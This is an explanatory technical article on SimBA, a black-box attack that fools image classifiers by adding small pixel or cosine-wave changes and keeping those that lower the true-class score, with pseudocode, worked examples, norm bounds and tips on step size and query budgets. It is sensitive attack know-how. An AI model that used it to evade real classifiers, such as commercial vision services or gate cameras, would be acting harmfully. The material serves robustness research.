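# SimBA: black-box attacks on image classifiers that search along pixel and frequency directions

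## Attacking a classifier through its scores alone

SimBA (Simple Black-box Attack) is an algorithm that alters an image so that a classifier gets it wrong, while the image looks unchanged to a person. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* as a baseline for later research. The attacker does not need to know how the classifier works internally, because the algorithm only makes small changes to the image and keeps those that lower the score of the correct answer.

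An image classifier takes an image as a grid of numbers and returns a score for every class on a fixed list, such as "panda" or "bagel". The scores are usually probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest score becomes the predicted label. An adversarial example is an ordinary image with a small, carefully chosen change that makes this label wrong. In an illustration from *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a network labels a photograph "panda" but gives a different label to a copy that looks identical to the human eye. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the effect in deep neural networks, the layered models behind most modern classifiers, in an early paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They also found that a change computed against one network could make a second network, trained on different images,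 mislabel the image.

Below, x is the original image, y is its correct class, and δ is the perturbation, or total change, so the classifier receives x + δ. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong class. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong class in advance and succeeds only if the classifier returns it. Targeted attacks are harder because fewer outcomes count as success. Most experiments in this field use classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 classes, so 999 classes are acceptable in an untargeted attack but only one is in a targeted attack.

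### How large a change is

Researchers commonly measure the size of δ in one of three ways. The L0 norm is the number of values in the image that changed. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. *Foolbox* (2017), a software toolbox for testing classifiers, first rescales the values so that the darkest possible is 0 and the brightest is 1, and the examples here do the same.

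The three norms can give very different sizes for the same change. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 values. Raising every value by 0.01 gives an L∞ norm of 0.01, an L0 norm of 150,528, and an L2 norm of 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.88. A viewer would see a very slightly brighter picture, if anything. Raising just fifteen values from 0 to 1 gives almost the same L2 norm, √15 or about 3.87, but an L0 norm of 15 and an L∞ norm of 1, and a viewer who looks closely may find coloured specks. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) acknowledges that no such metric perfectly measures what people perceive as similar. Guo and colleagues work mainly with the L2 norm, so a low figure in their results means that δ is short, but is only a rough guide to whether it is invisible.

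### What the attacker can see

How hard it is to find δ depends on what the attacker can learn about the classifier. In the white-box setting, the attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters, and can compute the gradient, which gives, for every value in the image, how fast the score would change if that value rose a little. The attacker can then change the image in the most damaging direction. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) reports that DeepFool, an attack of this kind, needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes through ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, to fool it.

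In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the classifier's parameters or gradients. In a score-based attack, such as SimBA, the attacker submits an image and receives the classifier's probability for each class. Each such exchange is one query. In the label-only setting, which is also black-box, the attacker learns only which class ranked first, not how close the others were.

Real services do not always fit one category. Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, returns scores for only some of its top labels. Brendel and colleagues argued that label-only attacks are the more realistic threat because deployed systems rarely expose any scores. Guo and colleagues pointed to Google Cloud Vision and its competitor Clarifai, which both return scores. The two positions are compatible because a score-based attack threatens services that publish scores, and a camera in a car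 or at a border gate may well not publish them.

The score matters because it moves before the label does. Suppose the classifier gives "panda" 0.90, and a small change brings this down to 0.88. The label is still "panda", so an attacker who sees only labels has learned almost nothing. An attacker who sees scores knows that the change went the right way. This is why Guo and colleagues state the untargeted problem in terms of the true-class score, p(y), rather than the label:

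minimise p(y | x + δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖₂ < ρ and number of queries ≤ B

Here p(y | x + δ) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class y for the changed image, ρ is the norm limit, and B is the query budget. The attacker can stop well before this probability reaches zero, because the label changes as soon as any other class scores higher than y. In a targeted attack, the attacker maximises the probability of a chosen wrong class under the same two limits.

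### Why queries were expensive before 2019

The queries in the budget B can cost money. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, noted that one Clarifai service charged upwards of $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, so a million-query attack would cost about $2,400. Guo and colleagues estimated that some competing attacks on Google Cloud Vision cost up to $150 per image. An operator can also limit how many queries a customer may send, which stops any attack that needs more.

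Early score-based attacks used so many queries because they tried to estimate the gradient, which the black-box setting hides. The direct method is to query the classifier with one value raised slightly, query it again with that value lowered slightly, and divide the difference in scores by the distance between the two values. That takes two queries per value, or 301,056 queries for one gradient of a 224 by 224 colour image, and an attack usually needs many gradients. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) calculated that one gradient would take 536,406 queries for Inception v3, an ImageNet network with inputs of 299 by 299 pixels.

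They avoided most of that work by updating 128 values at a time and searching over a coarse grid of 32 by 32 colour pixels, which they enlarged to full size. Their untargeted attack on Inception v3 succeeded on 88.9% of images. Its limit of 1,500 rounds, with 128 estimates each, still allows up to 384,000 queries per image.

An attacker can instead build a surrogate model, use full access to it to compute a perturbation, and hope that the perturbation also fools the target. Chen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. Targeted attacks through a surrogate succeeded at most 11.5% of the time, even though the surrogate had the same architecture as the target. ZOO, which queries the target directly, succeeded about 97% of the time. The remaining problem was to reduce the number of queries.

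NES (natural evolution strategies) replaces the value-by-value estimate with random probes. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues tested the image with patterns of random noise added and then subtracted, weighted each pattern by the score it produced, and averaged the results to get a rough gradient for the next update. Guo and colleagues call this the "QL attack", after the query-limited setting it was designed for.

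In targeted attacks on Inception v3, with 50 queries per gradient estimate, NES succeeded on 99.2% of images at a median of 11,550 queries, or about 230 updates. When the attacker could see only the top label and its score, the median rose to 49,624 queries, and with the label alone it rose to about 2.7 million. These figures come from variants of one method on one network, so comparing them gives a fair idea of how much information the scores carry.

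Random probes use many queries because, in a space of 150,528 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient. The cosine of the angle between them is typically around 1/√150,528, or 0.0026, where 1 would mean they point in the same direction. Each probe therefore adds very little to the gradient estimate, and the attacker has to average many of them before every update.

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, proved that NES gives nearly the same gradient estimate as least squares, a standard method that is optimal when the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. Better averaging would therefore not help much, and any large reduction in queries had to come from prior knowledge about the gradient.

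The Bandits attack uses two patterns in the gradient. Gradients at successive steps are very similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.9), so Bandits carries the previous gradient estimate over to the next step. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradients, so it treats all the pixels in each 6 by 6 tile alike. On Inception v3, with a limit on the L2 norm, Bandits averaged 1,858 queries and failed on 15.5% of images, while NES averaged 2,938 queries and failed on 34.4%.

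An experiment in the same paper is more directly relevant to SimBA. The attacker took a single step along the signs of the gradient, but only a randomly selected 20% of the signs were set correctly, and the rest were random. This still fooled the network on more than 60% of images, at an L∞ limit of 0.05. If a direction this crude is good enough, an attacker may not need to estimate the gradient at all.

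Label-only attacks needed even more queries. The boundary attack of Brendel and colleagues starts from an image that already has a wrong label, typically pure noise, and moves it in small random steps towards the original image while keeping the label wrong. The attack took about 1.2 million queries per image to converge on ResNet-50, though far fewer were enough to make the change too small to notice. Later work has improved on the early label-only methods. *ADBA* (2024) reports high success rates with few queries, and better results than four leading label-only attacks on six networks.

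### Success rate, queries and norm

Guo and colleagues judge an attack by its success rate, the number of queries it uses and the norm of its perturbation. The success rate is the share of images on which the attack reaches its goal within its limits. It is computed only over images that the classifier initially labels correctly, because misclassified images would count as successes without any attack.

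An attack can easily improve its success rate, query count or perturbation size by doing worse on another of these measures. A looser norm limit lets the attacker take bigger steps and use fewer queries, but makes the change to the image more visible. A low cap on queries makes the attack fail on difficult images, which lowers the average query count if only successes are included. The boundary attack has a success rate of 100% by construction because it starts from an image with a wrong label, so the relevant measure is how small a perturbation it reaches for a given number of queries.

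The query averages in the Bandits experiments can mislead on their own because they cover only successful attacks, with a cap of 10,000 queries. On VGG-16, another ImageNet network, Bandits averaged 594 queries and NES 1,244, but Bandits failed on 17.2% of the images and NES on only 11.6%. On Inception v3, the average instead made Bandits look worse, because it included many images that NES could not fool. Bandits averaged 1,858 queries over all the images it fooled, but 999 on those that NES had also fooled.

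Comparisons between papers are riskier still. In *Prior Convictions*, NES needed an average of 2,193 queries on ResNet-50 under an L2 limit. Guo and colleagues report an average of 28,174 for the same attack on the same type of network, with a success rate of 85.4%. An average that high is impossible under a cap of 10,000 queries. The settings also differed, since *Prior Convictions* tuned NES and used 10 probes per update for L2 attacks, while Guo and colleagues ran it with its default settings. The two averages differ about thirteenfold, which is a good reason to distrust any query count reported without its cap, norm limit and success rate.

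### Directions in an image

An attack that doesn't use the gradient needs another source of directions to try. SimBA takes them from an orthonormal basis, which we can illustrate with an image of two grey pixels. A direction is a way of changing the image, such as "brighten the left pixel" or "brighten both equally". A basis is a set of directions, none of them redundant, that can be combined to make every possible change. For the two-pixel image, "left pixel only" and "right pixel only" form a basis, written as (1, 0) and (0, 1).

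"Orthonormal" also means that every direction has length 1 and any two directions are perpendicular, so moving along one doesn't change the amount of the other. The pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) meets both requirements. Another pair that meets them has one pattern that brightens both pixels equally and one that brightens the left pixel and darkens the right by the same amount, each scaled to length 1. Either pair can produce any change to the image. To raise the left pixel by 3 units and the right one by 1, the first pair uses amounts of 3 and 1, and the second uses about 2.83 and 1.41. The L2 norm of the change is √10 in both cases.

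The second pair also illustrates frequency, which is how quickly brightness varies from place to place. "Both equally" has the lowest frequency because it does not vary at all, and "one up, one down" has the highest that two pixels allow. In a row of eight pixels, a smooth fade from light to dark has a low frequency, and a pattern that alternates light and dark at every pixel has a high one. In a photograph, a clear sky consists mostly of low frequencies, while fur and gravel contain many high ones.

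The discrete cosine transform (DCT) extends this idea to a whole image, with an orthonormal basis of wave patterns that range from very broad to very fine. A step of length 1 in the pixel basis changes a single value by 1. A DCT step of the same length spreads across the image, so in one colour channel of 224 by 224 pixels a typical value changes by only about 0.004.

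## The search step and the bound on the perturbation

SimBA takes an orthonormal basis and tests its vectors one at a time. Its inputs are the image x, the correct class y, the basis Q and the step size ε, and the attacker has to choose only Q and ε. Guo and colleagues report that the whole attack fits in fewer than 20 lines of PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. The untargeted version runs as follows:

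```
1  δ ← 0
2  p ← p(y | x)                              one query
3  while y is still the top class:
4      draw q at random from Q and remove it from Q
5      for α in (+ε, −ε):
6          p′ ← p(y | x + δ + αq)            one query
7          if p′ < p:
8              δ ← δ + αq  and  p ← p′
9              go to the next vector
10 return δ
```

The first two lines set the perturbation to zero and use one query on the clean image to get a baseline score for later comparisons. The loop condition on line 3 needs no new query, because the scores from the last accepted query already show which class ranked highest. If the classifier mislabels the clean image, the loop never starts and the attack returns a zero perturbation.

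In line 4, the attacker picks one of the remaining vectors uniformly at random and removes it from the set, so it cannot be picked again. In lines 5 and 6, the attacker adds ε times this vector to the current image, which includes all earlier accepted steps, and queries the model with the result. If p(y) has fallen, the attacker keeps the change and doesn't try subtracting the vector. Otherwise, the attacker subtracts ε times the vector from the current image instead and queries again. If that also fails to lower p(y), δ stays the same and the attacker moves on to another vector.

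SimBA takes the first direction that lowers the score at all, because the test in line 7 doesn't depend on the size of the drop. A fall from 0.8810 to 0.8809 passes just as a fall from 0.88 to 0.60 does. Looking for the best direction would take far too many queries. In the pixel basis, testing both signs of every vector for a single step takes as many queries as a full value-by-value gradient estimate. The test also treats every difference in score as real, which becomes a problem when the scores are noisy.

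With three or more classes, line 7 can reject an image that fools the classifier. Suppose y has a score of 0.40 and the runner-up has 0.39. A trial step raises them to 0.41 and 0.42 while lowering the scores of other classes. The label has changed, but p(y) has gone up, so the algorithm as written rejects the image. An attacker who checks the label after every query, even when the step is rejected, would catch such cases without extra queries.

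In the targeted version, the attacker picks a wrong class y′, keeps a step if p(y′) rises, and stops when y′ becomes the top class. Guo and colleagues write this as minimising −p(y′ | x + δ), so the same loop works for both attacks. But the targeted attack starts from a much worse position. If an ImageNet classifier gives "panda" 0.90, the other 999 classes share the remaining 0.10, or about 0.0001 each, and the attacker has to detect a slight rise in one of these scores. An accepted step may also leave p(y) unchanged, because the target class can take probability from the other wrong classes.

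The loop is not specific to images, since it requires only a number to compare before and after each change. Guo and colleagues suggest that it could also attack speech recognition systems and the networks that choose actions in reinforcement learning. Some later variants keep the loop but replace the true-class score with a different objective.

### A worked example

An "image" with four values and a classifier with two classes are enough to follow every query. Let the true-class score be

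p(y) = sigmoid(2 + g·δ), with g = (1, −0.5, 0.2, −3)

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. The product g·δ multiplies each entry of g by the matching entry of δ and adds up the results. The label changes when 2 + g·δ drops below zero, that is, when p(y) drops below 0.5. The attacker uses the pixel basis with ε = 0.5 and happens to draw vectors 3, 4 and 1, in that order.

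| Query | Change tried | 2 + g·δ | p(y) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none (clean image) | 2.0 | 0.881 | starting score |
| 2 | value 3 up by 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.891 | rejected |
| 3 | value 3 down by 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.870 | accepted |
| 4 | value 4 up by 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.599 | accepted |
| 5 | value 1 up by 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.711 | rejected |
| 6 | value 1 down by 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.475 | accepted, label changes |

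The attack succeeds with five queries after the first, and the perturbation is (−0.5, 0, −0.5, 0.5). Its L2 norm is 0.5√3, or about 0.866. An attacker who knew g could move in the direction opposite to g, and since g has length √10.29, or about 3.208, any such move longer than 2/3.208 ≈ 0.623 would change the label.

SimBA's perturbation is 39% longer than this, mostly because SimBA moves every value by the same amount, regardless of how much each one affects 2 + g·δ. The step on value 4 lowers the sum by 1.5, while the equally long step on value 3 lowers it by only 0.1. The last step also moves the image slightly past the boundary.

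The order of the draw also affects the outcome. Values 4 and 1 together lower the sum by exactly 2, which leaves the two classes tied, so the attack always needs at least one more value. If vector 2 or 3 comes last in the random order, three steps are enough and the norm is 0.866. If vector 1 or 4 comes last, the attack needs all four vectors and the norm is 1. Each case covers half of the 24 possible orders.

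### What each vector costs

The attack uses one query on a vector if the first sign works. It uses two if only the second sign works, or if both fail and it skips the vector. If the first sign works in a fraction *a* of the iterations, the attack therefore averages 2 − *a* queries per iteration.

SimBA skips no vectors in the example above because the quantity inside the sigmoid is linear in δ, so if raising a value increases the score, lowering it must decrease the score. In a real network, that quantity is curved, and it's possible that neither sign lowers the score. Suppose the true-class score along some vector is 0.80 − 0.1t + 0.5t², where t is the distance moved. The score is 0.875 at t = 0.5 and 0.975 at t = −0.5, so SimBA with ε = 0.5 skips the vector. With ε = 0.1, the first try gives a score of 0.795, and SimBA accepts the step. Whether a vector is useful therefore depends partly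 on ε.

Guo and colleagues report an average of 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update, depending on the dataset and the model. If every iteration counts as an update, the first sign tried lowers the score 50% to 60% of the time. If exactly one sign worked for each vector, a random first choice would succeed 50% of the time on average, so a higher rate requires some vectors for which both signs lower the score. This is plausible when the classifier is very confident, because the clean image may then be near a peak of p(y), where a step in either direction lowers it.

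The figure of 1.4 to 1.5 queries per iteration is harder to reconcile with another in the same paper. When Guo and colleagues sampled pixel directions around an image, only 73% had at least one sign that lowered the score. If exactly one sign worked for each of these, the first sign tried would succeed 36.5% of the time, and an iteration would take about 1.64 queries on average. The two figures agree only if both signs work for more than a quarter of all directions, and they do not report how often that happens. For planning a query budget, 1.4 to 1.5 is better treated as a rough average over whole attacks than as a property of any single basis.

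### Coordinate descent without derivatives

SimBA closely resembles coordinate descent, a standard way to minimise a function by changing one variable at a time while holding the others fixed. In SimBA, the variables are the amounts of each basis vector in δ, and their order is random. Ordinary coordinate descent calculates how far to move each variable, often using a derivative, and goes through the variables many times. SimBA moves a variable by ε or not at all, and visits it at most once.

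ZOO also belongs to this family, but it measures slopes before moving the image. In SimBA, each image the attacker submits is already the proposed next image. If the score falls, the attacker keeps that image, so one query both tests the change and makes it, but the attacker does not learn how steep the slope is.

SimBA is a kind of random search, a family of methods that propose a random change and keep it if the result improves. *Black-Box SimBA Attack on 2D Spirals*, a tutorial for a software package, names its implementation of SimBA "BasicRandomSearch". The tutorial attacks a classifier that sorts points in a plane into two spirals. A plane has only two perpendicular directions, so the algorithm as Guo and colleagues define it could take at most two steps there and move a point by at most ε√2. With an image of 150,528 values, the attacker can make up for a small ε by taking far more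 steps.

If the score is roughly linear near the image, SimBA always accepts the sign opposite to the gradient's sign along the vector it is testing. After k accepted steps, pixel SimBA has moved k randomly chosen values by ε each, all in the direction that lowers the score. The *Prior Convictions* experiment with mostly random gradient signs is similar, but SimBA leaves the other values unchanged, which keeps the perturbation shorter.

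The perturbation δ is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. If the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, the cosine of the angle between δ and the best direction, straight against the gradient, is about 0.8√(k/n) after k steps on an image with n values. With n = 150,528, this is 0.002 after one step and 0.04 after 400. A perturbation of length 4 after 400 steps therefore lowers the score about as much as a move of length 0.16 in the best direction. SimBA can work only if the decision boundary is very close, and Guo and colleagues start from the intuition that the exact direction matters little when the boundary is near.

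### Why the norm is ε√k

Write the perturbation after k accepted steps as δ = α₁q₁ + α₂q₂ + … + αₖqₖ, where each α is either +ε or −ε. The squared length of a sum is the sum of all pairwise products:

‖δ‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ(qᵢ·qⱼ)

The basis vectors are perpendicular, so qᵢ·qⱼ is zero whenever i and j differ, and only the k products of a vector with itself remain. Each vector has length 1, so each of these products equals ε². Therefore

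‖δ‖² = kε², and ‖δ‖ = ε√k

For a given number of accepted steps, the ℓ2 norm of δ does not depend on the signs of the steps or the choice of orthonormal basis. Skipped vectors add nothing to δ, and each iteration accepts at most one step, so the norm after T iterations is at most ε√T. It reaches that value only if every iteration accepts a step.

In their untargeted experiments, Guo and colleagues used ε = 0.2 and at most 10,000 iterations, which caps the norm at 0.2 × √10,000 = 20. For targeted attacks they allowed 30,000 iterations, which raises the cap to 34.6. These limits are loose in practice. Untargeted pixel SimBA ended with an average norm of 3.98, equivalent to only about 396 full steps.

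In pixel SimBA, each accepted step changes one value by ε, and no two accepted steps change the same value, so after k accepted steps the perturbation also has an L0 norm of k and an L∞ norm of ε. In the cosine basis, the vectors overlap and their changes to a single pixel can add up or cancel, so the number of steps does not determine the L∞ norm.

The result depends on drawing without replacement. Two steps along the same vector with the same sign give a length of 2ε instead of 1.41ε, and two steps with opposite signs cancel, which wastes the queries. Vectors that are not perpendicular cause a milder version of this problem. If two unit vectors meet at 60 degrees, one step along each gives a length of 1.73ε, and if they meet at 120 degrees, the length is only ε. For arbitrary unit vectors, the only guarantee is that the length after k steps is at most kε. For 400 steps of 0.2, that limit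 is 80, compared with 4 for perpendicular vectors.

This matters more when Q is smaller. Among 400 random draws with replacement from the 150,528 pixel vectors, the expected number of matching pairs is about 0.5, so repeats would hardly affect the norm. If the attacker restricts Q to 1/64 of its vectors, as SimBA-DCT initially does with r = 1/8, 2,352 vectors remain and the expected number of matching pairs rises to about 34.

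An attacker could build an orthonormal basis from random vectors. The usual method, the Gram–Schmidt process, subtracts from each new vector its overlap with all the earlier ones, so the attacker has to store every vector. Guo and colleagues rejected this method because the memory it needs grows with the number of vectors. At four bytes per number, 10,000 vectors for a 224 by 224 colour image would take about 6 gigabytes. Pixel and cosine vectors don't need to be stored because a short formula produces any of them on demand.

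### Clipping and the pixel scale

The derivation assumes that the attacker takes every step in full. However, pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, and a step can cross these limits. If a value is 0.95, adding 0.2 gives 1.15, which the attacker has to clip to 1, so the value changes by only 0.05. In the pixel basis, clipping can only shorten a step, so ε√k becomes an upper limit on the norm. A very bright or very dark image may therefore end with a smaller perturbation than the number of accepted steps suggests.

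In other bases, whether the bound holds can depend on how the attack clips. It still holds if the attack keeps the unclipped sum of steps and clips only the image sent to the classifier, because clipping then moves each value closer to the original or leaves it unchanged.

Clipping after every step and building on the clipped image can break the bound. For example, suppose two pixels have values (1, 0.5), ε = 0.2, and the basis is the earlier one that contains "both equally" and "one up, one down". The first step raises both pixels by 0.141, and clipping returns the first to 1. The second step lowers the first pixel by 0.141 and raises the second by 0.141. The final change is (−0.141, 0.283), and its length of 0.316 exceeds the bound of ε√2 = 0.283. With the safe procedure, the two changes to the first pixel cancel, and the length equals the bound.

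Guo and colleagues include no clipping in their pseudocode, and they give ε = 0.2 without naming a pixel scale. The scale is very unlikely to be the 0 to 255 of ordinary image files, because rounding to whole numbers would erase a change of 0.2. On a scale from 0 to 1, a step of 0.2 equals 51 of 255 brightness levels, which is clearly visible if one looks at that pixel alone. Some software also standardises pixel values before they enter the network, and the same ε then changes the picture by a different amount. Step sizes from different implementations can therefore be compared only after checking the pixel scale and any standardisation.

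Rounding can stop the attack when the steps follow cosine vectors. In one colour channel of 224 by 224 pixels, a step of 0.2 along one cosine vector changes no value by more than about 0.0018, less than half a brightness level. If the target accepts only files with 256 levels, every trial image rounds back to the clean image. The score does not fall, so SimBA rejects both signs of every vector it draws, and δ stays at zero. The attacker would need a larger ε or a target that accepts unrounded values.

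### Choosing the step size

A larger ε moves the score further with each query but also makes the perturbation larger. Under the linear approximation, each accepted step lowers the score by about ε times the average slope, so k steps lower it by an amount proportional to εk, while the norm of the perturbation grows only as ε√k. For the same fall in score, halving ε therefore doubles the number of steps and reduces the final norm by a factor of √2.

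Suppose an attack with ε = 0.2 needs 400 accepted steps. On the same image, the approximation gives the following figures for other step sizes:

| Step size ε | Accepted steps needed | Final L2 norm | Steps that fit within a norm of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 800 | 2.83 | 1,600 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 4.00 | 400 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 5.66 | 100 |

The last column shows the trade-off Guo and colleagues describe, in which a smaller ε allows quadratically more queries at a fixed norm. Halving the step from 0.2 to 0.1 allows four times as many steps, and the attack needs only twice as many. Doubling it from 0.2 to 0.4 allows 100 steps, but the attack needs 200, so it fails within that norm. An attacker with few queries and a loose norm limit should therefore take large steps, and one with plenty of queries should take small ones.

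The approximation is based on a measurement by Guo and colleagues, who added or subtracted randomly chosen vectors from an ImageNet image and plotted the change in a ResNet-50's true-class score against ε. On average the score fell almost in a straight line as ε grew, although along some directions it eventually rose again. They conclude that SimBA is not very sensitive to the choice of ε. But the measurement covers only single steps from a clean image, and the slopes may be quite different after several hundred accepted steps. It is therefore stronger evidence for the general shape of the trade-off than for the exact numbers in the table.

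Guo and colleagues kept ε at 0.2 throughout their ImageNet experiments and left an adaptive step size to future work. An adaptive attack could, for example, take long steps where the score falls steeply and short ones near the boundary, where a long step would mostly enlarge the perturbation. The norm formula would then become the square root of the sum of the squared step sizes, which is just as easy to track.

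### No norm limit and no second thoughts

Guo and colleagues pose an optimisation problem with a norm limit ρ and a query budget B, but their algorithm includes neither. The loop ends when the label changes, however large the perturbation is by then. The cap of 10,000 or 30,000 iterations limits the norm only indirectly, at a value far above what the attacks usually reach.

The formula gives an attacker a simple way to keep the perturbation's norm within a hard limit ρ, which is to stop after ρ²/ε² accepted steps, rounded down. For ρ = 3 and ε = 0.2, that is 225 steps. A cap on iterations would stop the attack too early because it would also count skipped vectors. If SimBA runs without a limit and is compared with a method that must stay within a norm of 3, SimBA's success rate includes images that it fooled with larger perturbations.

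SimBA also never undoes an accepted step, although a step that helped early on can do harm later. Suppose a two-class model has p(y) = sigmoid(1 − 0.2a − 2b + 3ab), where a and b are the changes to two pixels, and let ε = 0.5. The clean image has a score of 0.731. If SimBA draws a's pixel first, it raises a to 0.5, because this lowers the score slightly, to 0.711. It then raises b to 0.5, which lowers the score to 0.657. SimBA has now used both vectors and the score is still above 0.5, so the attack has failed.

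With the opposite order, SimBA first raises b, which brings the score down to exactly 0.5. Raising a now increases the score, so SimBA lowers a instead and succeeds with a score of 0.343. In the failed run, changing a from 0.5 to −0.5 at the end would have reached the same point, but SimBA could no longer use that vector. The same rule prevents SimBA from retrying a skipped vector, even if later steps have made it useful.

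In a large basis, the attacker can usually draw another vector, so a single bad step matters little. But the rule leaves δ somewhat longer than necessary. An attacker with queries left after the attack succeeds could remove accepted steps one at a time, using one query each time to check that the label stays wrong. Removing m of the k steps would reduce the norm from ε√k to ε√(k − m).

### Defaults in another implementation

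Software that offers "SimBA" does not always use the settings of the 2019 paper. The documentation for *art.attacks.evasion*, part of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, lists a version that defaults to ε = 0.1, 3,000 iterations and the DCT basis. These settings cap the perturbation's norm at 0.1√3,000, or about 5.5, compared with 20 in the untargeted experiments of Guo and colleagues. In the linear approximation, the largest fall in score depends on the step size times the number of iterations, which is 300 with the toolbox's defaults and 2,000 with the paper's settings. The default version can therefore fail on images where the original would eventually succeed.

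The toolbox also lets users replace the random order with a diagonal one, which starts in one corner of the grid and moves across it, with a random order only within each diagonal and across the colour channels. With pixel vectors, the first changes therefore all fall in one corner of the picture. The remaining vectors no longer have an equal chance of being picked next, but each vector still appears only once, so the norm formula holds.

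The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox requires a classifier that returns probabilities rather than logits, the raw outputs from which a network computes probabilities. With two classes and a single logit, as in the examples above, the attack accepts the same steps with either, because the probability rises and falls with the logit. With more classes, a step can lower the logit of y but lower the other logits even more, which raises p(y). An attacker using logits in the same loop would accept that step, although it makes the classifier more confident in the correct answer.

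## Pixel directions and cosine directions

Guo and colleagues tested SimBA with two orthonormal bases, one of single pixel values and one of cosine waves. The norm bound is the same for both, but steps of the same length change the image very differently.

### The pixel basis

A square colour image with sides of d pixels has 3d² values, one for each combination of colour channel, row and column. The pixel basis has one vector for each value, with a 1 in that value's position and 0 everywhere else. Each vector has length 1, and any two are perpendicular because their non-zero entries are in different positions. The vectors are the rows of the identity matrix.

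A pixel step usually changes colour as well as brightness because it affects only one channel. Raising the blue value of a grey pixel makes the pixel bluish, and lowering that value makes the pixel yellowish. After 400 accepted steps on a 224 by 224 image, SimBA has changed about 0.27% of the image's channel values, nearly all of them in different pixels.

Guo and colleagues describe the pixel version as an L0 attack, in which the attacker tries to change as few pixels as possible. The description fits only loosely, since the algorithm has no step that reduces the number of changed values. That number stays low only because the attack ends as soon as the label changes.

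### The cosine basis

The discrete cosine transform is a standard tool in image compression. SimBA-DCT takes its construction from *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018), which used it to speed up two earlier black-box attacks.

The simplest case is a row of d pixels. Let i be the position of a pixel and j the frequency of a wave, both running from 0 to d − 1. The wave with frequency j is

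φ(i, j) = cos[(π/d)(i + ½)j]

The number j counts the half-waves that fit across the row. At j = 0 the wave is flat, at j = 1 it fades once from light to dark, and at j = d − 1 it switches between light and dark at every pixel. A two-dimensional pattern multiplies a wave that runs down the image by one that runs across it:

q(i₁, i₂) = N(j₁) N(j₂) φ(i₁, j₁) φ(i₂, j₂)

with N(0) = √(1/d) and N(j) = √(2/d) for every other j

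The transform calculates how much of each pattern an image X contains:

V(j₁, j₂) = N(j₁) N(j₂) Σ X(i₁, i₂) φ(i₁, j₁) φ(i₂, j₂), summed over all i₁ and i₂

The inverse transform recovers the original image by multiplying each pattern by its coefficient V and adding up the results. To take a SimBA step, the attacker applies the inverse transform to a grid of coefficients with ε in one place and 0 everywhere else, which gives ε times one pattern. The attacker does not need to transform the photograph itself.

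For an image of 2 by 2 pixels, the formula gives four patterns in which each entry is +0.5 or −0.5. One is uniform, one has opposite signs in the left and right columns, one has opposite signs in the top and bottom rows, and one is a checkerboard. For a single row of two pixels, the formula gives the two patterns from the earlier example, "both equally" and "one up, one down".

Guo, Frank and Weinberger apply the transform to each colour channel separately, so each vector changes only red, green or blue. A 224 by 224 image has 3 × 224² = 150,528 cosine vectors, as many as it has pixel vectors. The indices in the formula should start at 0. The paper gives their range as 1 to d at one point, but a wave with j = d is zero at every pixel.

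### Why the transform preserves length

The norm bound requires patterns that are perpendicular and have length 1. Two waves with different frequencies j and k are perpendicular because their products at each position add up to zero over the row. The product of two cosines is half the sum of two other cosines, with frequencies j − k and j + k, and each of these adds up to zero when j and k differ. If its frequency is odd, the right half of the row cancels the left half. If its frequency is even, the row contains only complete waves, each of which adds up to zero.

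When j and k are equal, the cosine with frequency j − k is 1 everywhere. The squares of the wave's values then add up to d/2, or to d for the flat wave. Multiplying the wave by N(j) gives it length 1 in both cases.

In two dimensions, the overlap between two patterns is the overlap of their vertical waves times the overlap of their horizontal waves. This is 1 if both frequencies match and 0 otherwise. There are d² such patterns for the d² values in a channel, so they form a complete orthonormal basis. The argument that gave ε√k then shows that the squared length of X equals the sum of the squared coefficients:

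‖X‖₂ = ‖V‖₂

A step of length 0.2 in the DCT coefficients is therefore also a step of length 0.2 in the pixels. Definitions of the DCT differ in their constants, and the attack needs the right ones. Without N(j₁) and N(j₂), most patterns on a 224 by 224 image would have length 112, so changing one coefficient by 0.2 would change the image by 22.4. That exceeds 20, the largest norm SimBA's whole perturbation can reach in 10,000 iterations with the correct constants.

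### Why most other bases are hard to store

Guo and colleagues give two reasons for choosing pixel and cosine vectors: they suit images, and they have short formulas, so an attacker doesn't need to store them. A full basis without a short formula would take about 91 gigabytes to store for a 224 by 224 colour image, at four bytes per number.

The cosine basis saves memory because each pattern is a product of two one-dimensional waves. The attacker can store all 224 waves in about 0.2 megabytes and build any pattern with one multiplication per pixel.

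An attacker could also approximate a random basis with little computation by drawing each direction independently and discarding it after use. Random directions in a space this large are almost perpendicular, so the perturbation's norm would very likely end up very close to ε√k, but the bound would not be guaranteed. These directions would also look like fine noise, without the low frequencies that make SimBA-DCT efficient. Some later variants learn their directions from data instead.

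### One step of 0.2 in each basis

The formula shows why a cosine step of 0.2 changes no value by even half a brightness level, while a pixel step of the same length changes one value by 51 levels. No entry of a pattern can exceed the product of its two constants, which is at most 2/d, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the largest change to any value is

0.2 × 2/224 ≈ 0.0018, or about 0.46 of a brightness level

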